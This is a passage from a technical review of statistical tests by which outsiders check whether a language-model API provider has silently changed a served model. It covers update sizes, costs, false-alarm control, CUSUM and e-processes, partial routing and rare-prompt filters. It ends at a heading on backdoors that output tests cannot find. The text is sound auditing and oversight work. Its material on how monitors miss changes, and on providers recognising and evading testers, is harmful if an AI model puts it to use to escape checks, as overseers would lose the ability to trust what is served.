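Their explanation is geometric. Any update to a matrix is a sum of simple, rank-one pieces with sizes σ₁, σ₂ and so on, from largest to smallest. An update of rank *k* can contain only *k* pieces, so the best rank-*k* approximation *A_k* to a full update *A* has size

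$$\|A_k\| = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sigma_i^2} \le \|A\|$$

This explains only part of why the LoRA update was 3,000 times smaller. Even if a 1,000-by-1,000 update consisted of 1,000 equal pieces, keeping only eight would shrink it by a factor of √(1000/8), or about 11. Other features of the experiment probably matter more. LoRA changed only the attention layers, which hold a minority of the model's weights. One of LoRA's two thin matrices normally starts at zero, so their product grows slowly at first, which is consistent with the falling ratio in the table. Both methods also used the same learning rate, although practitioners commonly give LoRA a higher one.

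A provider's real LoRA update may therefore be larger than the benchmark's and easier to detect. The benchmark's smallest LoRA updates probably have almost no effect on answers. A complete log would still need entries for updates that small, but no affordable output test is likely to detect a missing entry.

### What monitoring costs on current models

Miao and colleagues checked list prices on 18 September 2026. GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 both cost $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. Border input tracking makes 15 requests an hour, or 131,400 a year. The 2026 study's estimate for live endpoints, $0.52 a year at much lower average prices, implies about seven input tokens per request, presumably because services add formatting to even the shortest prompt. With seven input tokens and one output token, a year of hourly checks at $2 and $10 would cost

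$$131{,}400 \times \frac{7 \times 2 + 1 \times 10}{1{,}000{,}000} \approx \$3.15$$

Reasoning can make testing far more expensive. Some endpoints serving Qwen3 32B, an open-weight model, returned no visible text until they had produced at least 256 reasoning tokens. If a model at these prices did the same and the provider charged for reasoning as output, each request would use 257 output tokens and the yearly cost would rise to about $340. Checking daily instead of hourly would cut that to $14. With 2,048 reasoning tokens, the most that Chauvin and colleagues (2026) allowed, hourly checks would cost about $2,700 a year. If the service hides the reasoning, the tester pays for these tokens and still can't use the method.

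The multiple-choice test by Miao and colleagues consists of five short questions, each sent 50 times. With reasoning off or set as low as each service allowed, one audit cost $0.035 on GPT-6 Sol and $0.048 on Claude Sonnet 5.5. Daily audits would cost about $13 and $18 a year, and hourly ones $307 and $420. The reference sample, with 1,000 answers per question, costs another $0.69 or $0.96. A tester could also use the method as a change test, but would have to collect a new reference sample after every update.

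Adding queries brings diminishing returns. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) identifies models from one-token answers to tasks in four languages. It tested 165 models with about 326,000 requests, or nearly 2,000 per model, for less than $35 in total. Its equal error rate, which is the error rate at the cut-off where false alarms and missed mismatches are equally common, was 7.3% with all the tasks and 10.6% with about 120 queries. A tester checking many endpoints may reasonably accept the higher error rate in order to send far fewer queries. But these figures are for telling models apart, which is easier than detecting a small update to one model.

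DailyBench monitored five models by running a version of HELM Lite, a collection of standard language-model tests, four times a day. According to Chauvin and colleagues (2025), the project stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. That is a modest sum for a company or regulator, but at the same rate of about $0.25 per model per run, testing 100 endpoints hourly would cost about $219,000 a year. Border input tracking on the same schedule would cost about $315 a year, or $3.15 per endpoint.

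### Larger models and other kinds of change

No model in either TinyChange study has more than 9 billion parameters, and many commercial services run much larger ones. Chauvin and colleagues (2026) found border inputs on endpoints serving Qwen3 235B, so the method can run on a model that large. But they didn't measure how often it detects a known small update to a model of that size.

Evidence on larger models comes mostly from other kinds of change. The MMD test by Gao and colleagues detected 8-bit versions of 70-billion-parameter models more often than 8-bit versions of most smaller models, but the text classifiers in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* did no better on 8-bit models with 70 and 72 billion parameters than on small ones. A tester therefore can't predict from a model's size alone whether a change will be detectable.

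Swaps between whole models are easy to detect, even among current production models. Miao and colleagues tested all 240 ordered pairs of 16 models, including neighbouring versions such as GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. For the four models whose results they report in detail, the test was correct more than 99.5% of the time with 50 answers per question. With ten answers per question, it was correct about 98% of the time for DeepSeek Flash and 91.5% for GLM-5.3.

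Leshin and colleagues tested several changes that TinyChange leaves out. They hosted models themselves, ran Stability Monitor every hour, and altered one thing at a time. The monitor detected a move from 16-bit to 8-bit weights on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model at the next check. It detected a change of serving program, from vLLM to Transformers, just as quickly. Detecting a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6 took 18 checks of 800 requests each, or 14,400 requests in total. These are individual demonstrations, so they show that the monitor can detect such changes but not how often it would.

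How well tests detect system prompt changes varies greatly between models. Miao and colleagues changed models' settings while keeping the models themselves the same, and ran 100 audits of each change on each model. Minor changes, such as a neutral system prompt or a shorter output limit, escaped detection in at least 69% of audits on Claude Sonnet 5.5 but often triggered alarms on the other three models. Larger changes, such as giving the model a persona or telling it to prefer the last option, triggered an alarm every time on GPT-6 Sol. But some escaped all 100 audits on Claude Sonnet 5.5, and some did on DeepSeek Flash. Testers checking system prompts therefore need to measure a test's power on the particular model.

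A tester can also use a method designed for system prompts. *Don't Change My View* (2025) describes Prompt Detective, by Levin and colleagues, which checks whether a service uses a known system prompt. It collects several answers to each task in a set from both the service and the model with the known prompt. A language model converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The method then averages the lists from each source and uses a permutation test to judge the difference. A tester who doesn't know the prompt could test for changes by using the service's earlier answers as the reference. Like log probability tracking, the method compares only averages, so it could miss a prompt that just makes answers more varied.

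### Which log fields each test can check

The table applies this evidence to the fields of a configuration log. "First-token probe" covers log probability tracking, border input tracking and Stability Monitor. "Long-answer test" covers MMD and the rank test on ordinary sampled answers. "Measured" means someone deliberately made the change and ran a test of that type, and "inferred" means the entry is based only on how the test works.

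| Log field | First-token probe | Long-answer test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weights | Yes, except very small updates (measured up to 9 billion parameters) | Swaps and larger updates (measured) |
| Precision | Yes for 8-bit weights on one 14-billion-parameter model (measured); probably on others (inferred) | Usually for 4-bit, sometimes for 8-bit (measured) |
| System prompt | Probably, because it precedes every answer (inferred) | Often, depending on prompt and model (measured) |
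| Sampling settings | Yes with sampled tokens, slowly for small shifts (measured); no with log probabilities (inferred) | Yes for large temperature changes (measured) |
| Output length limit | No (inferred) | Only if answers reach the limit (inferred) |
| Safety filter | No, unless it affects harmless prompts (inferred) | No, unless the test prompts trigger it (inferred) |
| Tools | Only if their descriptions enter every prompt (inferred) | Also if the test prompts lead the model to use them (inferred) |
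| Serving software | Yes for one change of serving program (measured) | Yes for a formatting fault (measured); otherwise uncertain (inferred) |

Whether a test catches a change to the default sampling settings depends on how the tester writes the requests. A request that specifies a temperature overrides the service's default, so a monitor that always sets the temperature to 0 can't detect a new default. To check the default, the tester has to send some requests that leave the temperature out.

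A tester can check an output length limit without statistics if the limit is low enough to reach cheaply. The tester asks for a very long list and notes where the answer stops. At $10 per million output tokens, a 4,000-token answer costs about $0.04, so a daily check would cost about $15 a year. That is nearly five times the cost of hourly border input tracking on the same model.

Tools are harder to check because a provider can add one without changing most answers. A tester could include questions that need current information, which a model can answer reliably only if it can search the web. But if the answers change, the cause will still be unclear. Miao and colleagues point out that their test can't distinguish an added tool or retrieval system from a different model, and neither can the other tests that only compare answers.

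## Why an unchanged service can look changed

The false-alarm rates given so far are mostly for single tests of an unchanged service that draws every answer from one fixed distribution. On a live service, the log probabilities vary with the traffic and the machine that handles each request. A monitor also repeats its test thousands of times a year, so even a test with an accurate false-alarm rate will raise many false alarms.

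### Rounding, traffic and hardware

Computers store numbers to limited precision, so the order of an addition can affect the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If the machine adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,008 rounds to 1,010. Computing each logit involves many such sums.

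The order of addition can change between identical requests because serving software processes several customers' requests together in a batch. Low-level routines on the processor split long sums into blocks, and the split depends on the batch's size, as LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains. Horace He and colleagues at the company Thinking Machines Lab, in an analysis quoted by Willison (2025), call changing batch sizes the primary reason that nearly all endpoints give varying results. They reject the common explanation that parallel processor cores finish in an unpredictable order. Most routines give the same result every time for the same batch, but a customer can't control which other requests are in it.

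Hardware is a second source of variation, since successive requests may reach different processors. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* found that the log probabilities of an answer's first 20 tokens differed between two Nvidia processors, the H100 and the A100, and between serving programs, even in a controlled setting. According to Chauvin and colleagues (2025), Zhang and colleagues (2024) used such differences to identify the hardware and software behind a service, because results are repeatable on the same platform but differ between platforms.

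These differences are large enough to affect tests that use only the output text. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* compared three models on an A6000 processor with the same models on an A100. At a cut-off of 0.05, the MMD test reported a difference in 8.4% to 14.2% of 500 trials, and the rank test in 5.8% to 9.4%. Over 500 trials, chance would typically move a true 5% rate by only about one percentage point, so it is unlikely to explain the higher figures. The paper treats any rate below 50% as no significant difference. That threshold may be adequate for a single audit, but an hourly monitor with a 14.2% false-alarm rate would raise about 1,240 false alarms a year.

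Traffic can also cause false positives in permutation tests, which assume that an unchanged service produces interchangeable answers. Suppose heavy traffic lowers a token's log probability by 0.05, while requests within the same hour differ by only 0.01. If the tester sends ten requests at 3 a.m. and ten at noon, the two groups won't overlap. Almost no shuffle will separate them as well as the real split does, so the test will report a change. Spreading both samples over a full day avoids this.

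In the TinyChange experiments on log probability tracking, Chauvin and colleagues (2025) imitated traffic by mixing their 16 test prompts with 48 random ones, so every batch had 64 requests, and they ran every batch on H100s. A live service has batches of varying size and may use several types of processor, so the method's score of 0.915 probably overstates how well it would do there. Chauvin and colleagues (2026) say that calibrating against hardware noise becomes critical as tests become more sensitive.

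Providers could remove the effect of traffic by using batch-invariant routines, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. They may be reluctant to, because the usual routines vary how they divide up the additions in order to run faster. Even with batch-invariant routines, outputs could still differ between processor types.

### Does a hardware change belong in the log?

Suppose a provider moves an endpoint from A100s to H100s without changing the weights, and a change test raises an alarm. Chauvin and colleagues (2025) would count this as a correct detection. They argue that any systematic change affecting outputs can harm reproducibility, whatever its cause, and that providers should disclose it. The definition of the served configuration supports this view because it includes everything that determines the answers.

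The same alarm is false for a customer who only wants to know whether they are getting the model they paid for. Miao and colleagues take this view when they ask that audits be robust to "benign deployment changes". Logging hardware is also impractical for a provider with a mixed fleet, which may send one request to an A100 and the next to an H100 and can't make a log entry for each.

The first answer is better for a completeness check, provided the log describes the fleet and not each request. An entry could list the permitted processor types and software versions, and the rule for dividing traffic among them. Adding H100s to an endpoint that had only A100s would then require a new entry, but routing one more request to an existing H100 would not. The tester's baseline would have to cover all the permitted variation, which makes the test less sensitive. In tests by Karvonen and colleagues,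 pooling two types of processor hid a small change in sampling temperature.

### Formatting differences

Restoring the missing leading space described earlier cut the MMD test's rejection rate on Hugging Face's Mistral 7B endpoint from 100% to 21.1%. Hardware could explain much of the remainder, since MMD also rejected the same model on an A100 13.8% of the time. But the rank test rejected the endpoint 18.8% of the time and the A100 copy only 5.8%, so the endpoint probably also differed from the local model in some other small way.

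Formatting can also disturb log probability tracking. On one endpoint from the provider Chutes, Chauvin and colleagues (2025) saw the returned tokens change while their probabilities stayed the same, and they suspect a superficial change in the tokenizer. If a tester matches tokens by their text, a respelled token looks like one token disappearing and another appearing. The tester can check for this by sorting the log probabilities in each response and comparing the sorted lists without the token text.

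For text, the equivalent check is to save the raw answers, strip leading and trailing spaces, and rerun the test. If the alarm disappears, the weights are an unlikely cause. The alarm still matters in a change test, though, because an endpoint that stops returning a leading space has probably had its serving software updated.

### How repetition multiplies false alarms

A test with false-alarm rate α, run *n* times on an unchanged service, raises α*n* false alarms on average. An hourly monitor runs 8,760 tests a year, so at α = 0.05 it raises 438 false alarms per endpoint. Chauvin and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 endpoints. Testing that many every hour for a year at α = 0.01 would produce about 16,600 false alarms. The strict border-input rule has an even higher false-alarm rate, about 25% for a single two-way tie.

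If the tests are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in *T* tests is

$$1 - (1-\alpha)^T$$

*Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* (2026) gives a probability of about 93% that a year of independent weekly tests at a level of 0.05 will raise at least one false alarm on an unchanged service. With hourly tests, the probability reaches 71% on the first day. Real tests are rarely independent. If they all use the same reference sample, an unlucky sample can cause a long run of false alarms. Averaged over many reference samples, *n* tests at level α still produce α*n* false alarms, but a particular tester may see far more or far fewer.

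A tester who checks one endpoint every hour needs a significance level of 1/8,760, or about 0.00011, to average one false alarm a year. A permutation test needs at least 8,759 random shuffles to produce a p-value that low. Averaging one false alarm a year across all 189 endpoints requires a level of about 0.0000006 and about 1.7 million shuffles. Ten requests in each sample are then too few, because their 92,378 distinct splits can't produce a p-value below about 0.00001. Thirteen requests in each sample would be enough, with 5.2 million splits.

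*Who Drifted* (2026) measured false alarms from repeated testing in a related setting, checking whether a language model that grades other systems' answers has changed. It used a common test that compares a recent average with a baseline at the 0.05 significance level after every observation. On two datasets, the test raised a false alarm in 75% and 67% of the series in which nothing had changed. In series with a change, 16 of 60 alarms on one dataset and 10 of 60 on the other came before the change.

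### Stricter cut-offs

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable error among the tests. If the tester plans *m* tests and uses a level of α/*m* for each, then

$$P(\text{any false alarm}) \le m \times \frac{\alpha}{m} = \alpha$$

Running each hourly test at a significance level of 0.05/8,760, or about 0.0000057, keeps the chance of any false alarm in a year to at most 5%, even if the tests depend on one another.

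A monitor with no planned end needs levels that shrink over time. One choice for test number *t* is

$$\alpha_t = \frac{6\alpha}{\pi^2 t^2}$$

because these levels add up to α over an infinite series. They soon become impractical for permutation tests. After one year of hourly tests with α at 0.05, the level is about 0.0000000004, and a single test would need 2.5 billion shuffles.

Stricter significance levels also reduce power. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) ran several change detectors, including one based on MMD, over 30 days of data with no change in distribution. The Bonferroni correction greatly reduced false alarms for all three detectors it was applied to, but it also made them less sensitive. A tester can make up for the lost power with larger samples. For a normally distributed test statistic, tightening the level from 0.05 to 0.00011 makes false alarms 438 times rarer,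 and keeping 80% power then takes about 2.8 times as many samples.

### The CUSUM chart

A stricter cut-off still applies to each check separately. If a small change makes the test's distance slightly larger at every hourly check, no single check may look unusual, although a hundred together would be convincing. The cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up this evidence across checks.

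Let *z_t* be the distance at check *t*, minus its usual average and divided by its usual standard deviation. The chart starts at 0 and follows the rule

$$C_t = \max(0,\; C_{t-1} + z_t - k)$$

The tester reports a change when *C_t* reaches a threshold *h*. The allowance *k* pulls the sum back towards 0 while the service is unchanged, and testers often set it to half the shift they want to detect. With *k* = 0.5, scores of 1.2, 0.9 and 1.5 would raise the sum from 0 to 0.7, then 1.1, then 2.1, though none of the scores is unusual on its own.

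The average run length is the mean number of checks before an alarm. It should be long while the service is unchanged and short after a change. If the scores are independent and normal with standard deviation 1, and their mean is δ, a standard approximation is

$$\mathrm{ARL} \approx \frac{e^{-2db} + 2db - 1}{2d^2}, \qquad d = \delta - k, \quad b = h + 1.166$$

For an unchanged service, δ is 0. With *k* = 0.5 and *h* = 7.22, the average run length is then about 8,760 checks, or one year of hourly monitoring. The table gives the mean number of checks needed to detect a lasting shift, both for this chart and for a test that evaluates each check separately and also averages one false alarm a year.

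| Shift, in standard deviations | Separate checks | CUSUM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1,400 | 70 |
| 1 | 280 | 15 |
| 2 | 22 | 5 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 2.4 |

An hourly CUSUM takes about 15 hours to detect a shift of one standard deviation, while separate checks take nearly 12 days. Separate checks are faster only for very large shifts.

The run length is an average, so a chart set for one false alarm a year has about a 63% chance of raising at least one in any given year. The formula also assumes a known average and standard deviation and no daily traffic cycle. On a live service, the tester would have to set *h* from a long record of quiet data, without being sure the service was unchanged during that time. Chauvin and colleagues (2025) suggest CUSUM as an alternative to their own alarm rule but didn't try it. The closest evidence comes from *Who Drifted*, which tested a relative of CUSUM called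 the Page–Hinkley test. After calibration, the test kept to its intended false-alarm rate but missed a subtle change.

### Tests that stay valid at every check

Another group of tests lets the tester look at the results as often as they like without raising the overall false-alarm rate. These tests treat evidence as winnings in a game. The tester starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that the service has changed, on terms that give no average profit if it hasn't. Statisticians call the record of this wealth an e-process. If *W_t* is the wealth after *t* bets, Ville's inequality states that for an unchanged service

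$$P\left(W_t \ge \frac{1}{\alpha} \text{ at any time}\right) \le \alpha$$

A tester who reports a change only when the wealth reaches 20 has at most a 5% chance of raising a false alarm, however long the monitoring lasts.

Suppose a border input is known to give tokens *A* and *B* equally often, and the tester bets on *A*. Each *A* multiplies the wealth by 1.5, and each *B* multiplies it by 0.5. If nothing has changed, the average multiplier is 1. If the service now always returns *A*, the wealth passes 20 after eight answers. If it returns *A* 70% of the time, an alarm takes about 40 answers on average. In general, the delay is roughly log(1/α) divided by the average growth in log wealth per answer. In an example from *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026), α is 0.01 and the growth is 0.05, so the delay is about 92 observations.

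In practice the tester doesn't know the original probabilities or which way to bet. Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, deal with both problems. For each prompt, their test takes one answer from the original model and one from the current model, and gives each answer a score between 0 and 1 for some behaviour, such as toxicity. If the scores are *b* and *b′*, the wealth is multiplied by

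$$S = \frac{1 + \phi(b) - \phi(b')}{e^{\varepsilon}}$$

Here φ is a small neural network, trained only on earlier answers to make the wealth grow as fast as possible. Its output stays between −1/2 and 1/2, so the wealth can't become negative. If the model hasn't changed, φ(*b*) and φ(*b′*) have the same average, so the average multiplier is exactly 1 when ε is 0.

Richter and colleagues fine-tuned three open-weight models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to remove their safety training, and saved ten versions of each. With up to 2,000 samples and α at 0.05, the test detected even the Llama-3 8B versions closest to the original almost 80% of the time. The measured false-alarm rate stayed below 5%, but the experiment had only 24 repetitions per model, so the proof supports that limit better than the measurement does.

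The tolerance ε lets small differences pass. A completeness check would normally set it to 0, but a tester could raise it to the distance between honest runs on different hardware. The behaviour score is a bigger limitation, since a toxicity score won't reveal an update that doesn't affect toxicity. The test also needs a fresh answer from the original model for every new answer from the service, because φ has already been trained on the old ones. On a closed service, the tester would have to collect these original answers before any change. At GPT-6 Sol's prices, enough one-token answers for one comparison an hour for a year would cost about $0.21.

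Long quiet periods cause trouble for tests of this kind. In the border-input example, an unchanged service usually reduces the tester's wealth, because one win and one loss multiply it by 0.75. After 100 such answers, the wealth is typically below one millionth. If the service then began to return only *A*, the alarm would take about 43 answers instead of eight. One solution is to place a new bet of 1 at every check and add up the wealth from all the bets:

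$$M_t = (M_{t-1} + 1)\,S_t$$

Here *S_t* is the multiplier at check *t*. If the tester reports a change when *M_t* reaches 8,760, the average time to a false alarm is at least 8,760 checks. As with CUSUM, this guarantees a minimum average run length but no longer limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm.

Two later studies support the approach. The e-process in *Who Drifted* had a false-alarm rate of 3% without calibration data. It detected each of three changes 97% of the time on one dataset and 83% to 100% of the time on the other. In *What Changed?* (2026), a similar test raised no false alarms but took 20% longer to detect changes. That test's guarantee only holds up to the first alarm, so a tester who restarts after each alarm has to divide α among the restarts.

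### Alarm rules on live services

Chauvin and colleagues used simpler rules for the two monitors they ran on commercial endpoints. For log probability tracking, they sent one request an hour and measured the distance between the latest 24 responses and the 24 before them. They computed the average and standard deviation of this distance over 100 hourly values, and flagged a change if the distance was at least 12 standard deviations above the average and greater than 1.0. Each window covers a full day, so a regular daily traffic cycle affects both windows equally.

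The delay depends on the size of the change. Suppose an update moves the average log probability of each listed token by Δ. After *j* hours, *j* of the latest 24 responses come from the new configuration, so the distance is about

$$\Delta \times \frac{j}{24}$$

The distance peaks at Δ after 24 hours and returns to its usual level after 48. If Δ is 2, the distance passes 1.0 after about 12 hours, and if Δ is 4, after about six. If Δ is less than 1, the rule never detects the change, even though a difference of 1 in log probability means a token has become 2.7 times more or less likely. The rule therefore loses much of the sensitivity the method showed on TinyChange. It also misses short changes unless they are large, since a change that lasts six hours is detected only if Δ is at least 4.

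These delays apply only if the 100 values used for the average and standard deviation come from before the change. If the values ran up to the previous hour, they would include the rising distances, which would increase the standard deviation. Even without any other noise, the distance would then fall below the 12-deviation limit by the fourth hour. A tester who copies the rule should leave a gap of at least a day between these values and the hour being tested.

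The false-alarm rate at twelve standard deviations depends on the shape of the noise. It would be practically zero if the noise were normally distributed. If only the average and standard deviation are known, the best general guarantee is that the rate is at most 1/(1 + 12²), or about 0.7%, which would allow 60 false alarms a year. The true rate is probably far lower, but nobody can calculate it without knowing how the service's noise is distributed.

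For border input tracking, Chauvin and colleagues (2026) checked each endpoint once a day against a fixed reference sample. They counted a change if the average total variation distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for at least four more. The tester therefore has to wait about four days to confirm a change and will miss any change that the provider reverses sooner.

False alarms are very rare. With five evenly tied prompts, an unchanged service reaches 0.5 on about one day in a thousand, and four such days in a row would be almost impossible if the days are independent. One monitored endpoint had only one border input. If that input were an even two-way tie, an unchanged service would reach 0.5 on a quarter of days, giving roughly a 2% chance of a false alarm over the 23 days of monitoring.

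About half of the changes that only settle two-way ties would fall below the threshold of 0.5 when distances are averaged over five prompts. Suppose the reference sample for a prompt split 28 to 22. The distance is 0.44 if the service now always returns the more common token and 0.56 if it always returns the other. A slightly lower threshold would catch more of these changes, and the four-day requirement would still keep false alarms rare.

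### Rolling and frozen baselines

The rule for log probabilities uses a rolling baseline, in which each day's responses become the reference for the next day. Border input tracking uses a frozen baseline, which stays the same until the tester replaces it. The choice matters most for gradual change. If the log probabilities drift by an amount *r* per day, the distances after *t* days are

$$D_{\text{rolling}} = r, \qquad D_{\text{frozen}} = r\,t$$

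With a drift of 0.05 a day, the rolling distance stays at 0.05, while the frozen distance reaches 1.0 after 20 days.

A series of small updates has the same effect. Suppose a provider makes an unlogged update every week, and each moves the log probabilities by 0.3 in the same direction. A rolling comparison with a threshold of 1.0 would miss every update. A frozen comparison would raise an alarm after the fourth, but it couldn't show how many updates there had been.

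With a frozen baseline, any error in the reference sample affects every later comparison, so the sample should be large and cover at least a full day of traffic. Once the distance passes the threshold, it usually stays above it, so a second change may go unnoticed until the tester collects a new reference. A tester can run the rolling and frozen comparisons on the same responses without sending more queries, using the rolling one to date sudden changes and the frozen one to catch gradual ones. Each comparison would then get half the permitted false-alarm rate, to keep the overall rate the same.

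## Changes that never reach the tester's sample

A tester can detect a change only if it affects the answers they collect. Few or none of those answers may be affected if the provider sends only a fraction of its requests to the changed model, or if the change matters only for unusual prompts. A dishonest provider may also recognise testers and keep serving them the old configuration.

### When only some requests reach the changed model

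Suppose a share *q* of requests goes to the changed model and the rest go to the old one. If *P* is the old model's distribution of answers and *Q* is the changed model's, the tester is now sampling from a mixture:

$$M = (1-q)P + qQ$$

The squared MMD is the squared distance between average feature lists. If those averages are μ_P for the old model and μ_Q for the changed one, the mixture's average is (1 − *q*)μ_P + *q*μ_Q. Therefore

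$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(P,M) = \left\| \mu_P - (1-q)\mu_P - q\mu_Q \right\|^2 = q^2\,\mathrm{MMD}^2(P,Q)$$

The random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of answers, so the tester needs about 1/*q*² times as many answers to each prompt to detect the smaller distance as clearly as before.

| Share of requests changed | Answers needed, relative to a full switch | In place of 250 answers |
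| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 4 times | 1,000 |
| 20% | 25 times | 6,250 |
| 16% | 39 times | 9,800 |
| 0.8% | 15,625 times | 3.9 million |

Adding prompts instead is much less efficient because this test compares answers only within a prompt. Random errors from separate prompts partly cancel, but the combined error falls only with the square root of the number of prompts. At ten answers per prompt, a 20% share requires about 625 times as many prompts.

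*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* measured this dilution on Llama-3 70B and Llama-3.1 70B. The researchers mixed stored answers from the full-precision and 8-bit versions, raising the 8-bit share from 0 to 100% in steps of 20 points. They ran 100 simulated MMD tests on each mixture, with 25 Wikipedia prompts and a significance level of 0.05. At a 20% share, the test's power was about 5%, the same as its false-alarm rate. A hundred simulations can't reliably distinguish 5% from 8%, but the test would be useless at either power. The paper concludes that random substitution defeats the test, which is true at the sample size it used. However, the experiment varied only the share, and the calculation above suggests that about 25 times as many answers would restore the lost power.

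Dilution also affects accuracy scores. In the same paper, Llama-3 8B scored 20.4% on a set of mathematics problems at full precision and 15.2% in an 8-bit format. If one request in five went to the 8-bit version, the expected score would drop by about one point, which is less than the full-precision model's standard deviation of 1.85 points between runs.

Border input tracking loses nearly all its power. In the earlier example with five even two-way ties and a cut-off of 1/2, the tester always caught a change that settled all five. If one request in five reaches the changed model, each tie moves only from 50–50 to 60–40. The three later answers then match on all five prompts with probability

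$$(0.6^3 + 0.4^3)^5 = 0.28^5 \approx 0.0017$$

That is barely above the false-alarm rate of 0.001.

The tester can avoid the 1/*q*² penalty if a single answer is enough to identify the changed model. If that model handles 20% of requests, a sample of 14 has a 95% chance of including at least one of its answers. Log probabilities could make such answers recognisable, because each response comes from one configuration and a large shift would put it well outside the usual spread. This advantage is lost with the distance that Chauvin and colleagues use, because it averages the responses first. With their live threshold of 1.0, a change that reaches a fifth of requests has to move the log probabilities by at least 5 to be detected. A tester could also look for a second cluster among the individual responses, but this would work only if the shift were larger than the noise from traffic and hardware.

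If a provider quantizes a model for a share *q* of its traffic to save money, its savings are proportional to *q*, while the tester's work grows as 1/*q*². Halving the share therefore halves the savings and quadruples the tester's work. A very small share would save too little to be worth hiding, but a mistake can affect any share of traffic.

### The routing error at Anthropic

One of the bugs that degraded Claude's answers in 2025 affected only a fraction of requests. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 were misrouted from 5 August to servers configured for an upcoming context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) of one million tokens. The error affected 0.8% of requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across machines, increased that share. It reached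 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, on 31 August.

Users began reporting worse answers in early August, but Anthropic found these reports hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August and deployed a routing fix on 4 September. Its evaluations had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company also says it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations and will now run evaluations continuously on its production systems.

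An outside tester using MMD would have struggled as well. To match the power of a 250-answer test on a full switch, the tester would have needed about 3.9 million answers during the first 24 days and about 9,800 during the worst hour, or nearly three a second. At $10 per million output tokens, 9,800 answers of 50 tokens cost about $5, so collecting that many every hour would cost about $43,000 a year for output alone. Even that might not have been enough, since Anthropic doesn't say how much the misrouted answers differed from normal ones.

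The routing was also "sticky", meaning that once a request had gone to a wrong server, its follow-ups were likely to go there too. A tester therefore can't assume that each request has an independent chance of reaching the changed model. In the extreme case, all of a tester's requests go to the same kind of server, and a tester at the 16% peak would have an 84% chance of collecting only normal answers, however many they requested. Opening many separate sessions would work better. Eighteen sessions would have a 95% chance of including at least one on the wrong servers. The tester should analyse each session separately, because pooling them would dilute the difference again.

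Misrouting was far rarer on other companies' platforms, peaking at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock and staying below 0.0004% on Google Cloud's Vertex AI. On Vertex AI, a tester would have needed at least 750,000 requests for a 95% chance of seeing a misrouted answer. A test that finds no problem on one provider's endpoint is therefore weak evidence about another's, even when both serve the same model.

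Another of the three bugs was easier to recognise from a single answer. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so some English prompts got answers containing Thai or Chinese characters. A search for out-of-place characters would probably need far fewer answers to find this fault than a general measure of distance would. Anthropic has since added such a check to its deployment process.

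### Changes inside a product

Providers often sell the same model directly to developers and inside their own applications, each with its own system prompt. A tester who samples the developers' endpoint may never see the effects of a change to an application.

This seems to have happened with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in April 2026. InfoQ (2026) reports that on 16 April Anthropic added an instruction limiting the text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100. Weeks of internal testing had shown no regressions, but broader tests later found a 3% drop in quality for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April. *Anthropic's April 23 Postmortem*, a post on the personal blog ice-ice-bear (2026), describes the instruction as one of three faults in the product layer, none of which affected the interface developers use to send prompts directly.

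If so, *q* was 0 for anyone testing that interface, and no sample would have been large enough to find the change. To check a log that covers Claude Code, a tester has to send requests through Claude Code. The change should have been easy to find there with daily tests, because final answers that usually ran well past 100 words would have become much shorter.

### Changes that affect only rare prompts

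A new safety filter might leave nearly all answers alone and block a few. Suppose a change affects a fraction *r* of prompts, and the tester sends *n* prompts chosen at random. The probability that none of them is affected is (1 − *r*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% gives

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-r)} \approx \frac{3}{r}$$

If a filter blocks one prompt in 10,000, the tester needs about 30,000 prompts for a 95% chance of triggering it at least once. With 50 input and 50 output tokens per prompt, that would cost about $18 at GPT-6 Sol's prices.

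A single refusal among 30,000 answers isn't enough to detect the change, though, because it could be chance and would hardly affect an overall distance such as MMD. Suppose the tester counts refusals in two equally large samples, one from before the change and one from after. If there were none before, five afterwards would give a one-sided p-value of 1/32, or about 0.03. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least five, the tester needs about 9/*r* prompts in each sample, or about 92,000 here. The tester also has to know that refusals are worth counting.

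Choosing prompts deliberately can reduce the number needed. If a filter on questions about medicines blocks 1% of medical questions, 300 medical questions give a 95% chance of triggering it at least once. Prompts with images and prompts in languages other than English are worth including, because OpenAI's September 2026 bug affected prompts with images, and Gao and colleagues found that French text revealed a quantized model that English text usually didn't. A tester with 300 prompts in each of ten categories has a 95% chance of encountering any given change that affects at least 1% of the prompts in one of them. The method still depends on the tester thinking of the right category.

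The trigger may also be unrelated to the prompt. In the third of Anthropic's 2025 bugs, a fast method for finding the most likely tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic confirmed the fault on Claude Haiku 3.5 but couldn't reproduce it on Sonnet 4, even with access to its own systems. Outsiders looking for such a fault can't control the batch size, so they would do best to spread their requests across different hours and levels of traffic.

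### Backdoors that no output test can find

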